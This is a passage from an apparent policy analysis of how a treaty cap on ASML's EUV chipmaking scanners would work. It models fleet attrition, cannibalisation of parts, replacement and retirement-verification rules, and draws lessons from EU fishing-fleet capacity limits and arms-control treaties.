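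None of this makes the accusation likely to be true. To matter for AI chips, a secret scanner would have to process thousands of wafers a month, the use ASML could detect most easily. But without a shared register of every scanner, ASML could only deny the accusation, and Washington could keep repeating it. Under an EUV cap, such a dispute between two member states could do serious damage even if no scanner had moved.

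### Reports of remote shutdown

ASML may also be able to disable a scanner remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC could do this to EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability. Neither company has publicly confirmed it. If the report is correct, a shutdown could take effect at once, while the loss of service takes months. But a treaty shouldn't count on a capability that only a company and a few officials know about. Member states would have to agree on who could order a shutdown, and they would have no public evidence that it would work or that an owner couldn't undo it. An owner that feared a shutdown would also have a reason to cut its scanners off from ASML, which would make ordinary service worse and monitoring harder.

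### What service policy means for an EUV cap

A ban on new deliveries could come with any of three service policies, and the choice would affect the fleet's output at least as much as the ban. With full service, ASML would keep repairing and upgrading scanners. The fleet would lose few machines, and its output could rise for years. ASML already spends part of its research budget on making the NXE scanners in customers' fabs faster and more reliable.

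A repair-only policy would aim to hold each scanner at its present performance, but many repairs are also improvements. ASML may no longer make the old version of a collector or laser, and the new version may deliver more light. Inspectors could let owners fit the new part but require the scanner to run no faster than before. They could check this from records of how many wafers it processed, which would be easier than judging every component.

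Even if ASML were limited to repairs, scanner output could still grow. If ASML raised the availability of its High NA scanners from 84% to the 93% it hopes for, their output would grow by about 11% without the scanners running any faster. A treaty could accept this gain or limit the number of wafer passes per scanner each year. ASML would also have to report repairs and upgrades separately for each machine, since its public accounts don't.

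Withdrawing service would force scanners into retirement. Few governments would do this to the whole fleet, because it would destroy the supply of advanced chips within a few years. Withdrawal makes more sense as a penalty for a country that breaks the agreement or, as MIRI fears, builds up chipmaking capacity and then leaves the agreement. A fleet cut off from ASML might lose half its output in the first year. The threat works only as long as the Netherlands, Germany and the United States all stay in the agreement.

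Stockpiled parts would weaken the threat of cutting off service. A country that planned to leave the agreement could first buy several years' worth of droplet generators and collectors. The MATCH Act would address the same risk for chipmaking equipment by requiring officials to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling before they could extend the 150-day deadline. The agreement could limit each owner to, say, three months of EUV spare parts, but repairs would then take longer whenever a shipment was late, even for owners who complied.

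## Whether a capped fleet would stay constant or shrink

A fleet that gets no new scanners can only lose machines. If it lost one in 250 each year, nearly the whole fleet would still be working after 20 years, but if it lost one in ten, half would be gone within seven years. Output could fall more slowly than the number of machines, or even rise, because the remaining scanners may get faster.

### If the retirement rate never changes

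Suppose a fleet starts with N₀ scanners and permanently loses the same share h of its working machines every year. After t years, the number still working is

N(t) = N₀ × exp(−ht)

For a fleet of 100 machines, this gives:

| Retirement rate h | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 96 | 92 | 173 years |
| 3% | 74 | 55 | 23 years |
| 10% | 37 | 14 | 7 years |

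The 0.4% rate is the average for all of ASML's machines, most of them DUV tools that the company still supports. It includes tools that owners scrapped because nobody wanted them. Owners would rarely scrap EUV scanners for that reason under a ban on deliveries. Demand for new machines is already so strong that some customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026).

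An annual loss rate of 3% fits a pessimistic reading of the same record, in which every machine lost was more than 20 years old. ASML assumes a 20-year life. If that is the average and losses come at random, the annual rate is 5%, which would leave 61 machines after ten years and 37 after twenty.

No fleet that ASML services has shown losses of 10% a year. At that rate, a scanner would run for an average of ten years before it had a fault that nobody could fix. Losses might reach that level if ASML kept servicing scanners but some of its suppliers closed. Without ASML's help, a fleet would shrink much faster, with scanners perhaps running for an average of two years before such a fault.

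There seems to be no public count of how many EUV scanners their owners have permanently lost. The fleet has run for about 1,400 machine-years. At an annual loss rate of h per scanner, the chance of no losses over that time is exp(−1,400h), which drops below 5% once h exceeds about 0.2%. If no scanners have been lost, that would suggest that young EUV scanners are at least as durable as DUV tools.

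The absence of losses would be much weaker evidence about older EUV scanners than about newer ones. Going by the yearly shipments that Maas and colleagues list, scanners have accumulated only about 220 machine-years past the age of five. Even if none had been lost in that time, the loss rate could still be as high as about 1.4% a year.

If "constant" means losing at most a tenth of the machines in ten years, the annual loss rate h has to stay below 1.05%. An EUV fleet could therefore lose scanners at two and a half times the DUV rate and still count as constant.

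### Accidents, earthquakes and war

Loss rates from independent causes add up. If wear removes 0.4% of the fleet each year and accidents, such as fires or botched moves, remove another 0.2%, the total annual loss rate h is 0.6%. After 20 years, 89 of 100 machines would be left, compared with 92 if wear were the only cause.

Earthquakes have so far damaged EUV scanners less than their delicacy might suggest. TSMC reported that the magnitude 7.2 earthquake off eastern Taiwan in April 2024 damaged a few of its tools but none of its EUV machines. A worse earthquake closer to a fab could still damage them.

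War is harder to include in the model because it could destroy a large part of the fleet at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the scanners are in Taiwan and that each year there is a 1% chance of a war that destroys them all. This adds 0.4 percentage points to the average yearly loss, about as much as ordinary wear. After 20 years, wear alone would leave about 92 of 100 machines, while wear and a war would leave about 55. The chance of no such war in that time is 82%, so the weighted average is about 85 machines, which neither outcome would produce.

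A fleet that negotiators expected to decline slowly could lose two fifths of its capacity in a week. They could not have predicted this loss from the average retirement rate, so an agreement would need a separate provision for sudden losses.

### If old scanners fail more often

A constant rate means that a 25-year-old scanner is no more likely to fail for good this year than a new one. Engineers often use the Weibull distribution to drop this assumption. The share of machines that survive to age t is then

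S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

and the retirement rate at that age is

h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β−1)

Here η sets the time scale and β sets how steeply the rate rises. With β = 1, the rate is constant. *Simulation model for the study of maintenance actions* (Diaz, Muñoz-Añasco and colleagues, 2023) models the parts of its simulated machines with a version that has an initial failure-free period.

In a Weibull model with β = 4 and η = 27.4 years, half of all scanners are retired by age 25. The annual retirement rate rises from 0.09% at age 5 to 0.7% at age 10, 5.7% at age 20 and 19% at age 30.

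If this were the true curve, today's fleet would show little sign of it. At the scanners' current ages, the expected number of losses so far is about 0.6, and there is a better than even chance that none has failed. A constant rate of 0.4% would have produced more losses by now, five or six.

The next table applies the same curve to a fleet frozen at the end of 2026, when the average scanner will be a little under four years old. It again starts from 100 machines.

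| Retirement rate | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.4% | 96 | 92 | 89 |
| Constant 3% | 74 | 55 | 41 |
| Rising with age | 93 | 56 | 11 |

For ten years, a fleet that follows the ageing curve is hard to distinguish from one that retires at the average rate for DUV tools, but then it collapses. The earliest warning would come from the 53 NXE:3400-series scanners that ASML shipped before 2020, though even that would come slowly. By the age of 15, the group would have lost about five machines on the ageing curve and about three at a constant 0.4% a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the age of 20, in the late 2030s, it would have lost about 13 on the ageing curve and about four at the constant rate.

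This curve retires machines faster than experience with DUV tools suggests. It would remove a third of them by age 22, whereas the PAS 5500 line had lost only 5–10% at about that age. ASML also replaces worn modules, which is another reason to doubt that scanners age this way. However, the PAS 5500's record doesn't show how well EUV mirrors will last.

Spare parts may become unavailable before the scanners wear out. Mangara (2015), in *On Some Methods of Reliability Improvement of Engineering Systems*, notes that near the end of a machine's life, failures become more frequent and spare parts harder to get. Owners also tend to stop buying spares because they expect to replace the machine soon. Under a cap, they would not expect to replace it and would probably buy as many spares as they could. But if the only supplier of a part closed in year 12 of the cap, a scanner delivered in 2026 would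 be affected as much as one delivered in 2018. The Weibull curve does not account for this because it depends only on each machine's age.

### When fewer machines print more wafers

Suppose that the output of each working scanner grows at a rate g. The fleet's capacity, measured in wafer passes, is then

C(t) = C₀ × exp((g − h)t)

so it falls only if h is larger than g. With g at 3% and h at 0.4%, a fleet of 100 machines would shrink to 96 in ten years while its capacity rose by 30%. If h were also 3%, capacity would stay level although 26 machines had gone. At 10%, capacity would halve.

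ASML's recent progress would justify a high value of g. The company has raised the throughput of the NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour and plans 260 for its successor, the NXE:3800F, around 2028 (ASML, 2026). It expects to reach 330 by 2031 with its 1,000-watt source. An increase from 230 to 330 in five years is growth of about 7% a year.

These figures are for the best machines, though, and the 1,000-watt upgrade may never reach earlier models. ASML rated the NXE:3400 series at 112 and 135 wafers an hour, and Maas and colleagues list packages that raise its throughput to between 137 and 160.

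Every scanner also has some maximum speed, so its output can't grow exponentially for decades. It makes more sense to ask how long a one-off gain could offset the loss of machines. If upgrades eventually multiply the output of each scanner by G, capacity falls back to its starting level after

t = ln(G) / h

years. A gain of 43%, the full step from 230 to 330 wafers an hour, would last 90 years at a retirement rate of 0.4%, 12 years at 3% and less than 4 years at 10%. At 10%, ASML might not finish the upgrades before the gain was gone. If only a tenth more output was still available, it would last 24 years at 0.4% and about 3 years at 3%.

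How much upgrades could still add to a capped fleet's capacity depends partly on when the cap starts, because upgrades installed beforehand raise the starting capacity and leave less room for growth afterwards. ASML's chief executive called the upgrade business surprisingly strong in the third quarter of 2026, according to trend.at.

Upgrades are also becoming harder for outsiders to see. ASML (2026) told investors that software now leads much of its upgrade business, and that these upgrades take little machine time and raise productivity immediately. Border inspectors, who could stop a new laser, would not see a software update.

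Owners could expose more wafers with their existing scanners, even without upgrading them. In June 2022, according to Maas and colleagues, the best scanner averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day over a week. Of the 181 scanners shipped by the end of that year, only 51 exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, or about 1,400 a day. Some of the others had only just arrived, and a fab can't keep every scanner supplied with enough wafers to run constantly at full speed. Even so, a chipmaker that couldn't buy another scanner would try hard to bring its existing ones closer to the best scanner's output.

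Better availability also helps, although it can't exceed 100%. ASML is targeting 90% availability for its High NA machines by the end of 2026. Van Gerven counted only ten of them running in July, so improving their availability makes little difference to the fleet as a whole.

### Taking parts from other scanners

How much cannibalisation helps once ASML can no longer supply some modules depends on which ones fail and how often.

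Suppose that a scanner has several critical modules that nobody makes or repairs any more, and that module i fails at a rate λᵢ. Without swapping, the first failure of any module ends the scanner, so the rates add up:

N(t) = N₀ × exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )t)

With perfect swapping, owners can gather the broken modules into a few scanners and keep the rest complete. The number of working scanners then equals the number of surviving modules of the scarcest type:

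N(t) ≈ N₀ × exp(−λₘₐₓ t)

where λₘₐₓ is the largest single rate. Five modules that each fail at 4% a year add up to 20%. After five years, that leaves 37 of 100 scanners without swapping and 82 with it.

Swapping modules helps most when failures are evenly spread across them. If the five failure rates were 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%, they would still add up to 20%, and 37 scanners would survive without swapping. With swapping, failures of the 10% module would limit the fleet to only 61 scanners.

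This is an old idea in reliability theory. Mangara traces it to an early model with a "minimum condition", under which the scarcest type of part determines how well the system performs. Simon's *The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization* (1972) extended that model to cases where some swaps aren't allowed. *Cannibalization Policies for Multistate Systems* simulates six policies that range from no swapping to unrestricted swapping, and most real fleets fall between those extremes.

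EUV scanners would fall short of perfect swapping for several reasons. One is chance. Even if all five modules fail at 4% on average, one type will have worse luck than the others, and that type sets the limit. A single owner with 100 scanners should therefore expect about 77 to be working after five years. If ten owners had ten scanners each and refused to share parts, the total would be about 67. (Both figures assume that modules in idle scanners fail as often as the rest.)

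Sharing parts would be difficult because the owners are competitors in different countries, export rules may restrict transfers, and a module from an NXE:3400C won't necessarily fit an NXE:3800E. An agreement meant to preserve the fleet could set up a common pool of parts, while one meant to shrink it could forbid transfers between owners.

Some modules may also be impossible to move between scanners. *A Model to Study* (Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues, 2002) reports that about 25% of the parts in an F-16 fighter are hard to cannibalise, compared with only ten or so items in the A-10, an attack aircraft. If a module can't be swapped, the scanner is lost when that module fails, although its other modules remain useful as spares. The fleet then shrinks at the combined rate of the modules that can't be moved or the highest rate among the others, whichever is higher. If two of the five modules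 couldn't be moved (the projection optics and a main frame, say), the rate would be 8% and 67 scanners would be left after five years.

Cannibalisation also takes more work than a normal repair. Besides removing the failed part and installing a working one, someone has to take the part out of the donor and eventually replace it. Mangara cites American government figures of 850,000 cannibalisations on Air Force and Navy aircraft over five years, which took 5.5 million hours of work, or about six and a half hours each.

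The extra work would cause little downtime for EUV scanners. With five modules, each failing at a rate of 4% a year, a working scanner would need a swap about once every five years. Even if each swap took a month, the scanner would lose less than 2% of its time.

Damage during removal would not change the result much either. If one swap in ten ruined the module, the fleet would shrink by about 4.3% a year instead of 4%, leaving 80 scanners after five years rather than 82. The fleet could shrink faster if removal also damaged neighbouring parts or if the donor scanners were worn. Diaz and colleagues found in simulations that swapping parts kept fleet availability acceptable during shortages, but they warn that it works less well when owners move the same part repeatedly or use parts near the end of their lives.

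The U.S. Air Force assumed perfect swapping when it calculated how many spares it would need in a war, but assumed no swapping for its peacetime stocks, according to *Estimating Aircraft Recoverable Spares Requirements with Cannibalization of Designated Items* (Gaver, Isaacson and Abell, 1993). The study recommended a middle course in which only parts designated in advance would be swapped. An EUV cap could last for decades, so the peacetime case is the closer comparison, and 82 scanners is best read as an upper limit.

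Cannibalisation can't make up for losing the supply of a consumable that lasts only months. Suppose that the supply of droplet generators stops, nobody can rebuild them, and there are no spares. Each generator lasts about 700 hours, so those in 100 running scanners have on average 350 hours left, or 35,000 hours in total. The owners could run all the scanners for about two weeks, ten of them for five months or one of them for four years, but the total output would be the same. Stripping a scanner is more useful when the part needed is a stage or a laser, which would still have years of life left.

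### The answer for each kind of cap

Whether the fleet stays constant depends on the cap and the service policy that comes with it. The table assumes owners want as much output as the rules allow.

| Service policy | Ban on new deliveries | One-for-one replacement | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service and upgrades | slowly fewer machines; output rises, then drifts down | same number; output rises | output stays at the ceiling; fewer machines needed |
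| Repairs only | slowly fewer machines; output falls about as slowly | same number; output roughly level | output stays at the ceiling if owners can replace losses |
| No service | number and output collapse | new machines soon fail too | output falls far below the ceiling |

If new deliveries were banned but full servicing continued, the fleet would stay close to constant for ten or twenty years. At retirement rates of 0.4% to 1% a year, 82 to 92 of every 100 machines would remain after 20 years. If upgrades and heavier use raised each machine's output by a fifth, total capacity would be 98% to 111% of its starting level. The fleet could instead shrink if machines failed more often late in life, or if a supplier closed and nobody else could make its modules. If each machine had five such modules, each failing at 4% a year, capacity would start falling within about five years, even if working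 modules were swapped perfectly between machines.

Under a repair-only policy, the same 82 to 92 machines would remain, and output would fall as their number fell. The decline would be so slow that most people would call the fleet constant. Output would grow instead if owners found ways to run their scanners harder, which a rule on upgrades wouldn't prevent.

One-for-one replacement keeps the number of machines constant as long as someone can build the replacements. With 370 scanners worldwide and a retirement rate of 0.4% a year, about three new ones would be needed every two years, compared with the 48 ASML sold in 2025. Keeping a factory and its suppliers open for so few machines would be extremely expensive, and if ASML stopped making them, the cap would in effect become a ban on deliveries. A 3% retirement rate would create demand for about 11 machines a year, which would be easier to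 sustain, so a more durable fleet could be harder to replace.

Replacement would add little to output if owners could replace only scanners that had failed beyond repair. If 0.4% of scanners failed this way each year, owners would replace about 8 in 100 over 20 years. Even if each new scanner were twice as fast as the old one, capacity would grow by only about 8%. Capacity could grow much more if owners were also allowed to scrap working scanners for newer models.

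A ceiling on output leaves some room for losses. If each scanner could produce a fifth more than at the start, the fleet could lose a sixth of its machines and still reach the ceiling. Losing that many would take 46 years if 0.4% of the machines were retired each year, and 6 years if 3% were. After that, output would stay constant only if owners could buy new machines. A ceiling set above what the fleet can produce would have no effect at first, and output would rise towards it.

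Without service, the kind of cap hardly matters, because a new scanner would need the same support as the old ones. This would change if owners learned to make or rebuild the parts that wear out fastest. Their scanners would then fail every few years instead of every few weeks, and cannibalising some scanners for parts would become worthwhile.

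## Rules for replacing a scanner and proving its retirement

If a cap allows replacement, negotiators must decide what an owner gets for giving up a scanner and how the owner proves it is gone. A mistake on either point would let capacity grow while the official count stayed the same.

### Four replacement rules

The chipmaker in the earlier example has 100 NXE:3600Ds, which together handle 16,000 wafers an hour. Suppose ten of them fail beyond repair, and any replacements are NXE:3800Es, each rated at 220 wafers an hour.

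| Rule | New scanners | Total scanners | Wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0 | 90 | 14,400 |
| One for one by count | 10 | 100 | 16,600 |
| One for one by rated output | 7 | 97 | 15,940 |
| One new scanner for every two lost | 5 | 95 | 15,500 |

Only replacement by count raises capacity, and by less than 4%. The gain rises to 37% if the owner may also replace every scanner that still works.

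A discount on the count doesn't necessarily prevent this. If an owner gets r new scanners for each old one, capacity falls only if

r < T_old / T_new

where T is rated throughput. For these two models the threshold is 0.73. Three new scanners for every four old ones would look like a cut, but would raise capacity by 3%. Once ASML sells a machine that handles 330 wafers an hour, which it expects by 2031, the threshold drops to 0.48, and even one new scanner for every two NXE:3600Ds would add a little capacity. Negotiators would have to revise the ratio with each new model.

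A discount on output doesn't go out of date in this way. The EU once had such a rule for fishing vessels. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2371/2002* (2002) let a new vessel of more than 100 gross tonnes built with public aid join the fleet only if 1.35 times its capacity had left. At the same ratio, a chipmaker would have to retire 297 wafers an hour of capacity, or nearly two NXE:3600Ds, for each NXE:3800E it added.

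### What owners would do under each rule

An owner that could not replace a retired scanner would gain nothing by declaring it retired. The owner would keep a broken scanner for parts and leave it on the register in case someone found a way to repair it.

Replacement by count makes it profitable to scrap working machines. In the earlier example, replacing a six-year-old NXE:3600D with a new NXE:3800E would support 13,000 more finished wafers a year, and the new machine would cost about €43 million a year to hold. If each extra wafer were worth €3,600 under the cap, the swap would bring in about €47 million a year, slightly more than the holding cost. A scanner rated at 330 wafers an hour would bring in about €134 million a year more than the old one, so the swap would be profitable even if the new machine cost twice as much to hold.

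Negotiators might respond by allowing replacement only after a failure that nobody can repair. Owners would then have a reason to wear their scanners out. They could run the light source at full power, put off cleaning or turn down an expensive repair, and inspectors would struggle to tell neglect from bad luck. If every scanner qualified for replacement at a fixed age, say 15 years, owners would have less reason to ruin one, though they would scrap machines that still worked.

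Replacement by rated output removes most of the incentive to replace a working scanner. For each NXE:3600D, the owner would get capacity equal to 0.73 of an NXE:3800E, with no gain in output. It would save about €7 million a year on service, energy and floor space, at the costs assumed for a capped market, but would pay about €31 million a year to hold its share of the new machine. Most owners would therefore wait until the old scanner really stopped working.

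If an owner has to retire two scanners to get one, it will spend more on repairs. When it does want a new scanner, it will look for the cheapest second machine to retire, probably one that has already stopped printing. The EU had this problem when it paid owners to scrap fishing vessels. Spain required a vessel to have fished for at least 90 days in each of the two previous years, or 120 days in the last one. Yet the European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011) describes a vessel that had been idle since a severe fire in September 2007. Its owner applied the following June, showed that the vessel had fished for more than 120 days in the year before, and received €1.6 million. An EUV cap should require a retiring scanner to have printed wafers recently, unless the owner reported its failure when it happened.

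### How replacement worked for EU fishing vessels

The EU has used a replacement rule for its whole fishing fleet since 2003. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1380/2013* (2013), which contains the current version, lets a country add capacity without public aid only after at least the same amount has left its fleet. Capacity scrapped with public aid can't be replaced. Each country also has a capacity ceiling. The EU measures capacity as engine power in kilowatts and as gross tonnage, which reflects a vessel's enclosed volume.

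By those measures the scheme worked. The European Parliament's *Common fisheries policy (CFP)* (2019) summarises an official evaluation that found countries almost always stayed within their limits from 2003 to 2017, and that the few breaches were below 1%.

The fleet's ability to catch fish is another matter. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the tonnage and engine power of the 12 countries that were members in 1992 fell by 29% between then and 2008. It assumed that better technology made each vessel 3% more effective every year, or 60% over the period. The remaining fleet could therefore catch more than before:

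0.71 × 1.60 = 1.14

This 14% increase is uncertain because it depends almost entirely on the assumed 3% annual rate of technical improvement. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* estimates that rate at 3.5% on average but only 1.4% for industrial fleets. At 1.4%, the European fleet's effective capacity would have fallen by 11%. It would have stayed the same at about 2.2%. Most of the period also came before the present scheme, when the EU set countries targets for reducing their fleets. Still, the calculation shows that a 29% cut on paper reduced effective capacity by much less, if at all.

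The gains came from better electronics for finding fish, better gear and more efficient propulsion, none of which necessarily adds tonnage or engine power. CFFA's *Can the EU modernise its fishing fleet without increasing fishing pressure* notes that two vessels with the same registered power can differ greatly in what they catch. EU auditors found that the owner of a British vessel had used public money to fit a new propulsion nozzle. The vessel then went faster and caught more, although the rules barred aid for anything that increased its ability to catch fish.

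Tonnage also counts space that doesn't add to a fishing vessel's catch, such as crew cabins and batteries. A scanner's rated throughput is a better measure because it is a rate of output. But it leaves out availability, so a chipmaker could gain capacity by keeping its machines running for more of the day.

Owners can also understate a rating. Inspectors tested engines on 68 vessels in 14 EU countries and measured more power than was certified in 51% of the checks, according to Agence Europe's *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*. Oceana (2025) analysed 50 trawlers and purse seiners in the Spanish Mediterranean and judged that 94% had more power than their certificates stated. Some owners had altered the devices that limit engine power. A chipmaker could do something similar if ASML sold it an NXE:3800E limited by software to 160 wafers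 an hour and someone later removed the limit.

The EU will require continuous monitoring of engine power on some high-risk vessels from January 2028, according to EU Reporter. Monitoring scanners should be easier, because fabs already have to track every wafer, and inspectors could compare those records with each scanner's rating.

Unused allowances caused a separate problem in EU fishing. A country can wait a long time before replacing a vessel that leaves its fleet, so unused capacity accumulates. *Can the EU Fishing Fleet Be Decarbonised Without Raising Capacity Ceilings?* (Burant, 2026) puts the combined ceilings at about 1.67 million gross tonnes and the active fleet at under 1.2 million. The active fleet could grow by about 40% without exceeding the ceilings, or somewhat less once registered but inactive vessels are counted. Under an EUV cap, an owner who retires a scanner should therefore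 lose the right to replace it after, say, two years. Otherwise a fleet that had shrunk for a decade could suddenly return to its old size.

Denmark instead reduced its fishing fleet by letting owners trade their quotas. The fleet's tonnage fell by 27% between 2003 and 2009, mostly without public money for scrapping, because owners could buy a neighbour's quota and had less need for the boat. A tradable cap on the number of wafers processed could reduce the number of scanners in the same way, but only if it were low enough to leave some of them idle.

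Fisheries also have catch quotas, which limit the damage from errors in measuring the fleet. An EUV cap might have no such backup. But inspectors would have to track only a few hundred scanners from one manufacturer, rather than tens of thousands of vessels.

### When a rebuilt scanner becomes a new one

Scanners get new parts throughout their lives, so a cap needs a test that distinguishes a repaired machine from a new one. Without that test, ASML could deliver a new scanner in pieces and label them as spare parts.

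One test could treat a scanner as the same machine for as long as it keeps the main frame that carries its serial number. Another could treat it as new once its owner has replaced more than half of its value. A third could depend on the projection optics, which are the hardest part to make. The table applies each test to three awkward cases.

| Case | Main frame | Half the value | Projection optics |
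|---|---|---|---|
| New laser, source vessel and collector | same scanner | probably the same | same scanner |
| Scanner assembled from spares | new, unless the frame is from an old scanner | unclear, since there was no original | new, unless the optics are from an old scanner |
| NXE:3600D upgraded to 220 wafers an hour | same scanner | depends on the cost of the upgrade | same if the optics stay |

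Replacing the whole light source should count as a repair, though a large one, because its parts wear out anyway. The value test works poorly for such routine repairs. An owner who spends €10 million a year on parts for a €231 million scanner will have replaced half the machine's value in less than 12 years through ordinary maintenance. Counting only the last five years of repairs would solve that problem. But the test would still depend on part prices, which ASML sets, and both ASML and its customer could gain from a low invoice.

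A scanner assembled from spares should count as new. The frame test gives that result if the frame is new, but not if the frame came from a retired scanner. This could easily happen, since ASML already reuses old frames and cores in its DUV tools. ASML also designs its High NA machines to share as much as possible with the NXE line, and wants a common platform for both early in the next decade. Parts of an old NXE scanner might then fit a much more capable machine.

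The upgraded NXE:3600D shows the limits of all three tests. It could keep its frame, optics and most of its value while printing 37% more wafers, so neither "new" nor "old" describes it well. ASML did similar work on a smaller scale when it brought early NXE:3800Es up to full specification, which includes a stronger light source, a new wafer handler and faster wafer stages.

A cap that limits output should therefore treat an upgrade as a partial replacement. Upgrading eight NXE:3600Ds to 220 wafers an hour would add 480 wafers an hour, so the owner would have to retire three others. A simpler method is to limit the part that raises output. The EU did this for some fishing vessels. A new engine bought with public aid had to be at least 20% less powerful than the one it replaced, except in small-scale coastal fishing, according to EU Monitor. Under an EUV cap, a replacement light source might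 have to be no more powerful than the original.

The best way to count scanners is probably by frame and optics together. A register would list the serial numbers of both, and an owner could get a new frame or set of optics only by handing in the old one. Repairs would then leave the count unchanged, while anyone assembling an extra scanner would need a frame and a set of optics that were not on the register. Zeiss makes all the mirrors, so its shipping records could be used to check the register. Because serial plates can be moved, Zeiss could also measure and record the tiny errors in each mirror's shape to identify it.

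### What would prove retirement

To prove convincingly that a scanner has been retired, its owner has to give up parts that the machine can't run without and that nobody can easily replace. An empty bay shows only that the scanner has moved, and the scanner's electricity use and service visits would also stop if the owner put it in storage.

Arms-control negotiators solved a similar problem for tanks. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals to make a surprise attack harder (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2022). The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing* contains the rules for surplus tanks. A state had to bring each tank, with at least its hull, turret and main gun, to a reduction site. It could then choose from several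 methods of destruction, including cutting the tank apart, or convert a limited number of tanks into civilian vehicles such as bulldozers.

States could not keep the listed parts to build new weapons but could salvage and reuse everything else, according to the official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

For an EUV scanner, the list should include at least the main frames and the projection optics. The owner could then keep the laser, stages, pumps and electronics as spares for its other machines. A longer list would leave owners with fewer spares from retired scanners, so the remaining fleet would wear out sooner. Negotiators who wanted the fleet to shrink could add the stages and the source vessel.

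Cutting a frame through the points where it holds the optics would ruin it. Stripping off a mirror's coating would prove little, since Rigaku can apply a new one, so the owner would have to break the mirror or grind away its shape.

Destroying good optics would be wasteful if other scanners needed them, and dangerous for the whole fleet if Zeiss ever stopped making them. Owners could instead hand them over to a storage site controlled jointly by several member states. A chipmaker whose optics failed could exchange the damaged set for one from the site. The site would have to be in a country that all members trusted to stay in the agreement.

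Disabling a machine without destroying it invites disputes. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side convert launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted toward its limits. The United States converted 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 B-52H bombers, and Russia complained for years that it couldn't confirm the changes were irreversible. Removing a scanner's optics but storing them nearby would raise the same suspicion that the machine could be restored.

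Under the earlier START I treaty, the US Department of State's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) covers fixed structures, but also has a procedure for eliminating the missiles that mobile launchers carried. Destroying a launcher would not have been enough if its missile could be moved to another one. Scanner optics pose a similar problem, because a set of mirrors is much easier to hide than a 180-tonne machine.

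Under the CFE Treaty, states destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the deadline in November 1995, but several fell behind. Belarus stopped its reductions and said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them. It resumed in October 1995, too late to meet the deadline, after Germany promised support and the first technical assistance arrived. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Russia also said they couldn't finish on time (IFSH, 1997).

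Scanner owners would object even more strongly, because a used scanner might sell for €60 million or more, while a surplus tank earns its owner nothing. The right to buy a new machine would be a natural reward for destroying an old one, but a ban on new deliveries rules that out, so governments might have to pay owners. They should probably do so only once. The European Commission's *Reform of the Common Fisheries Policy* (2009) reports that permanent scrapping payments did little to reduce fishing fleets' capacity, because vessel owners took the expected payment into account when they invested.

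Commercial secrecy also makes scanners harder to inspect than tanks, which soldiers could watch being cut up in a field. TSMC would not want foreign inspectors beside its production lines. A scanner's owner could instead seal it in front of inspectors and send it to one of ASML's refurbishment factories for destruction. The replacement could be installed in the meantime, but it should not print wafers for sale until the inspectors had confirmed that the old machine had been destroyed. This is less strict than the EU's rule that old capacity must be removed before new capacity is added, and it would save the owner months of lost output.

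The scanner's retirement then has to be recorded correctly. When auditors checked the EU's fishing register in 2010, three of the 65 British vessels scrapped with EU aid still appeared as active, and the other 62 were listed as scrapped without aid. France had made the same mistake for 87 of its 155 vessels. Scrapping a vessel with aid was supposed to lower the country's ceiling on fleet capacity, so these errors left the ceilings too high. An EUV register would be small enough for ASML, the owner and the inspectors to check every entry against their own records.

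### How to count stored scanners and spare modules

A stored scanner should count as a full scanner until its owner destroys it. Otherwise, a chipmaker could put an old machine in storage, buy a new one to replace it and later bring the old one back into use.

Both arms treaties counted stored weapons. The CFE Treaty allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, of which at most 16,500 could be in active units. New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including launchers for tests and training. By the same logic, scanners at imec or in ASML's own laboratories should be on the register, even if they have a separate allowance.

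A chipmaker might have legitimate reasons to store scanners, such as a slump or a move to another fab. MIRI's draft agreement has a rule for AI chips that could apply here. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, if inspectors can't be sure how the hardware is being used, the owner has to switch it off and inspectors continuously verify that it stays off. For a stored scanner, inspectors could seal the crates or keep the optics somewhere else. Reinstalling a scanner takes months, so occasional visits would give plenty of warning.

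Spare modules are harder to count because a healthy fleet needs some. But nobody can build more scanners than there are frames or sets of optics. If F is the total number of usable frames and O the total number of usable sets of optics, installed or spare, then

maximum number of scanners = the smaller of F and O

With 370 scanners, 20 spare frames and 6 spare sets of optics, the total could rise to at most 376 scanners, because each one needs its own set of optics. Negotiators could therefore limit the number of machines by strictly controlling the optics, without counting lasers and pumps.

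The fleet might not need many spare sets of optics. If 1% of its 370 scanners lost their optics each year and Zeiss took 18 months to supply replacements, an average of between five and six scanners (370 × 0.01 × 1.5) would be waiting at any time. Ten spare sets would cover most bad years, and turning all ten into extra scanners would enlarge the fleet by less than 3%.

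## How the resale of scanners should be treated

Selling a used scanner doesn't change the number of scanners in the world, but it can move capacity to another country or bring an idle machine back into production. An EUV cap therefore needs a rule for resale, even though no public record seems to name both the buyer and the seller in a completed sale of a used EUV scanner.

### Used EUV scanners so far

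The best-documented transfer took place within one company. In March 2022, an EUV scanner from Intel's development fab in Oregon arrived at its new fab in Leixlip, Ireland. Engineers Ireland reports that it crossed the Atlantic in four Boeing 747 cargo planes and finished the journey on more than 35 trucks. Over 100 ASML staff helped set it up. Preparing the building had taken 18 months, partly because the scanner needed ceilings ten feet higher than usual.

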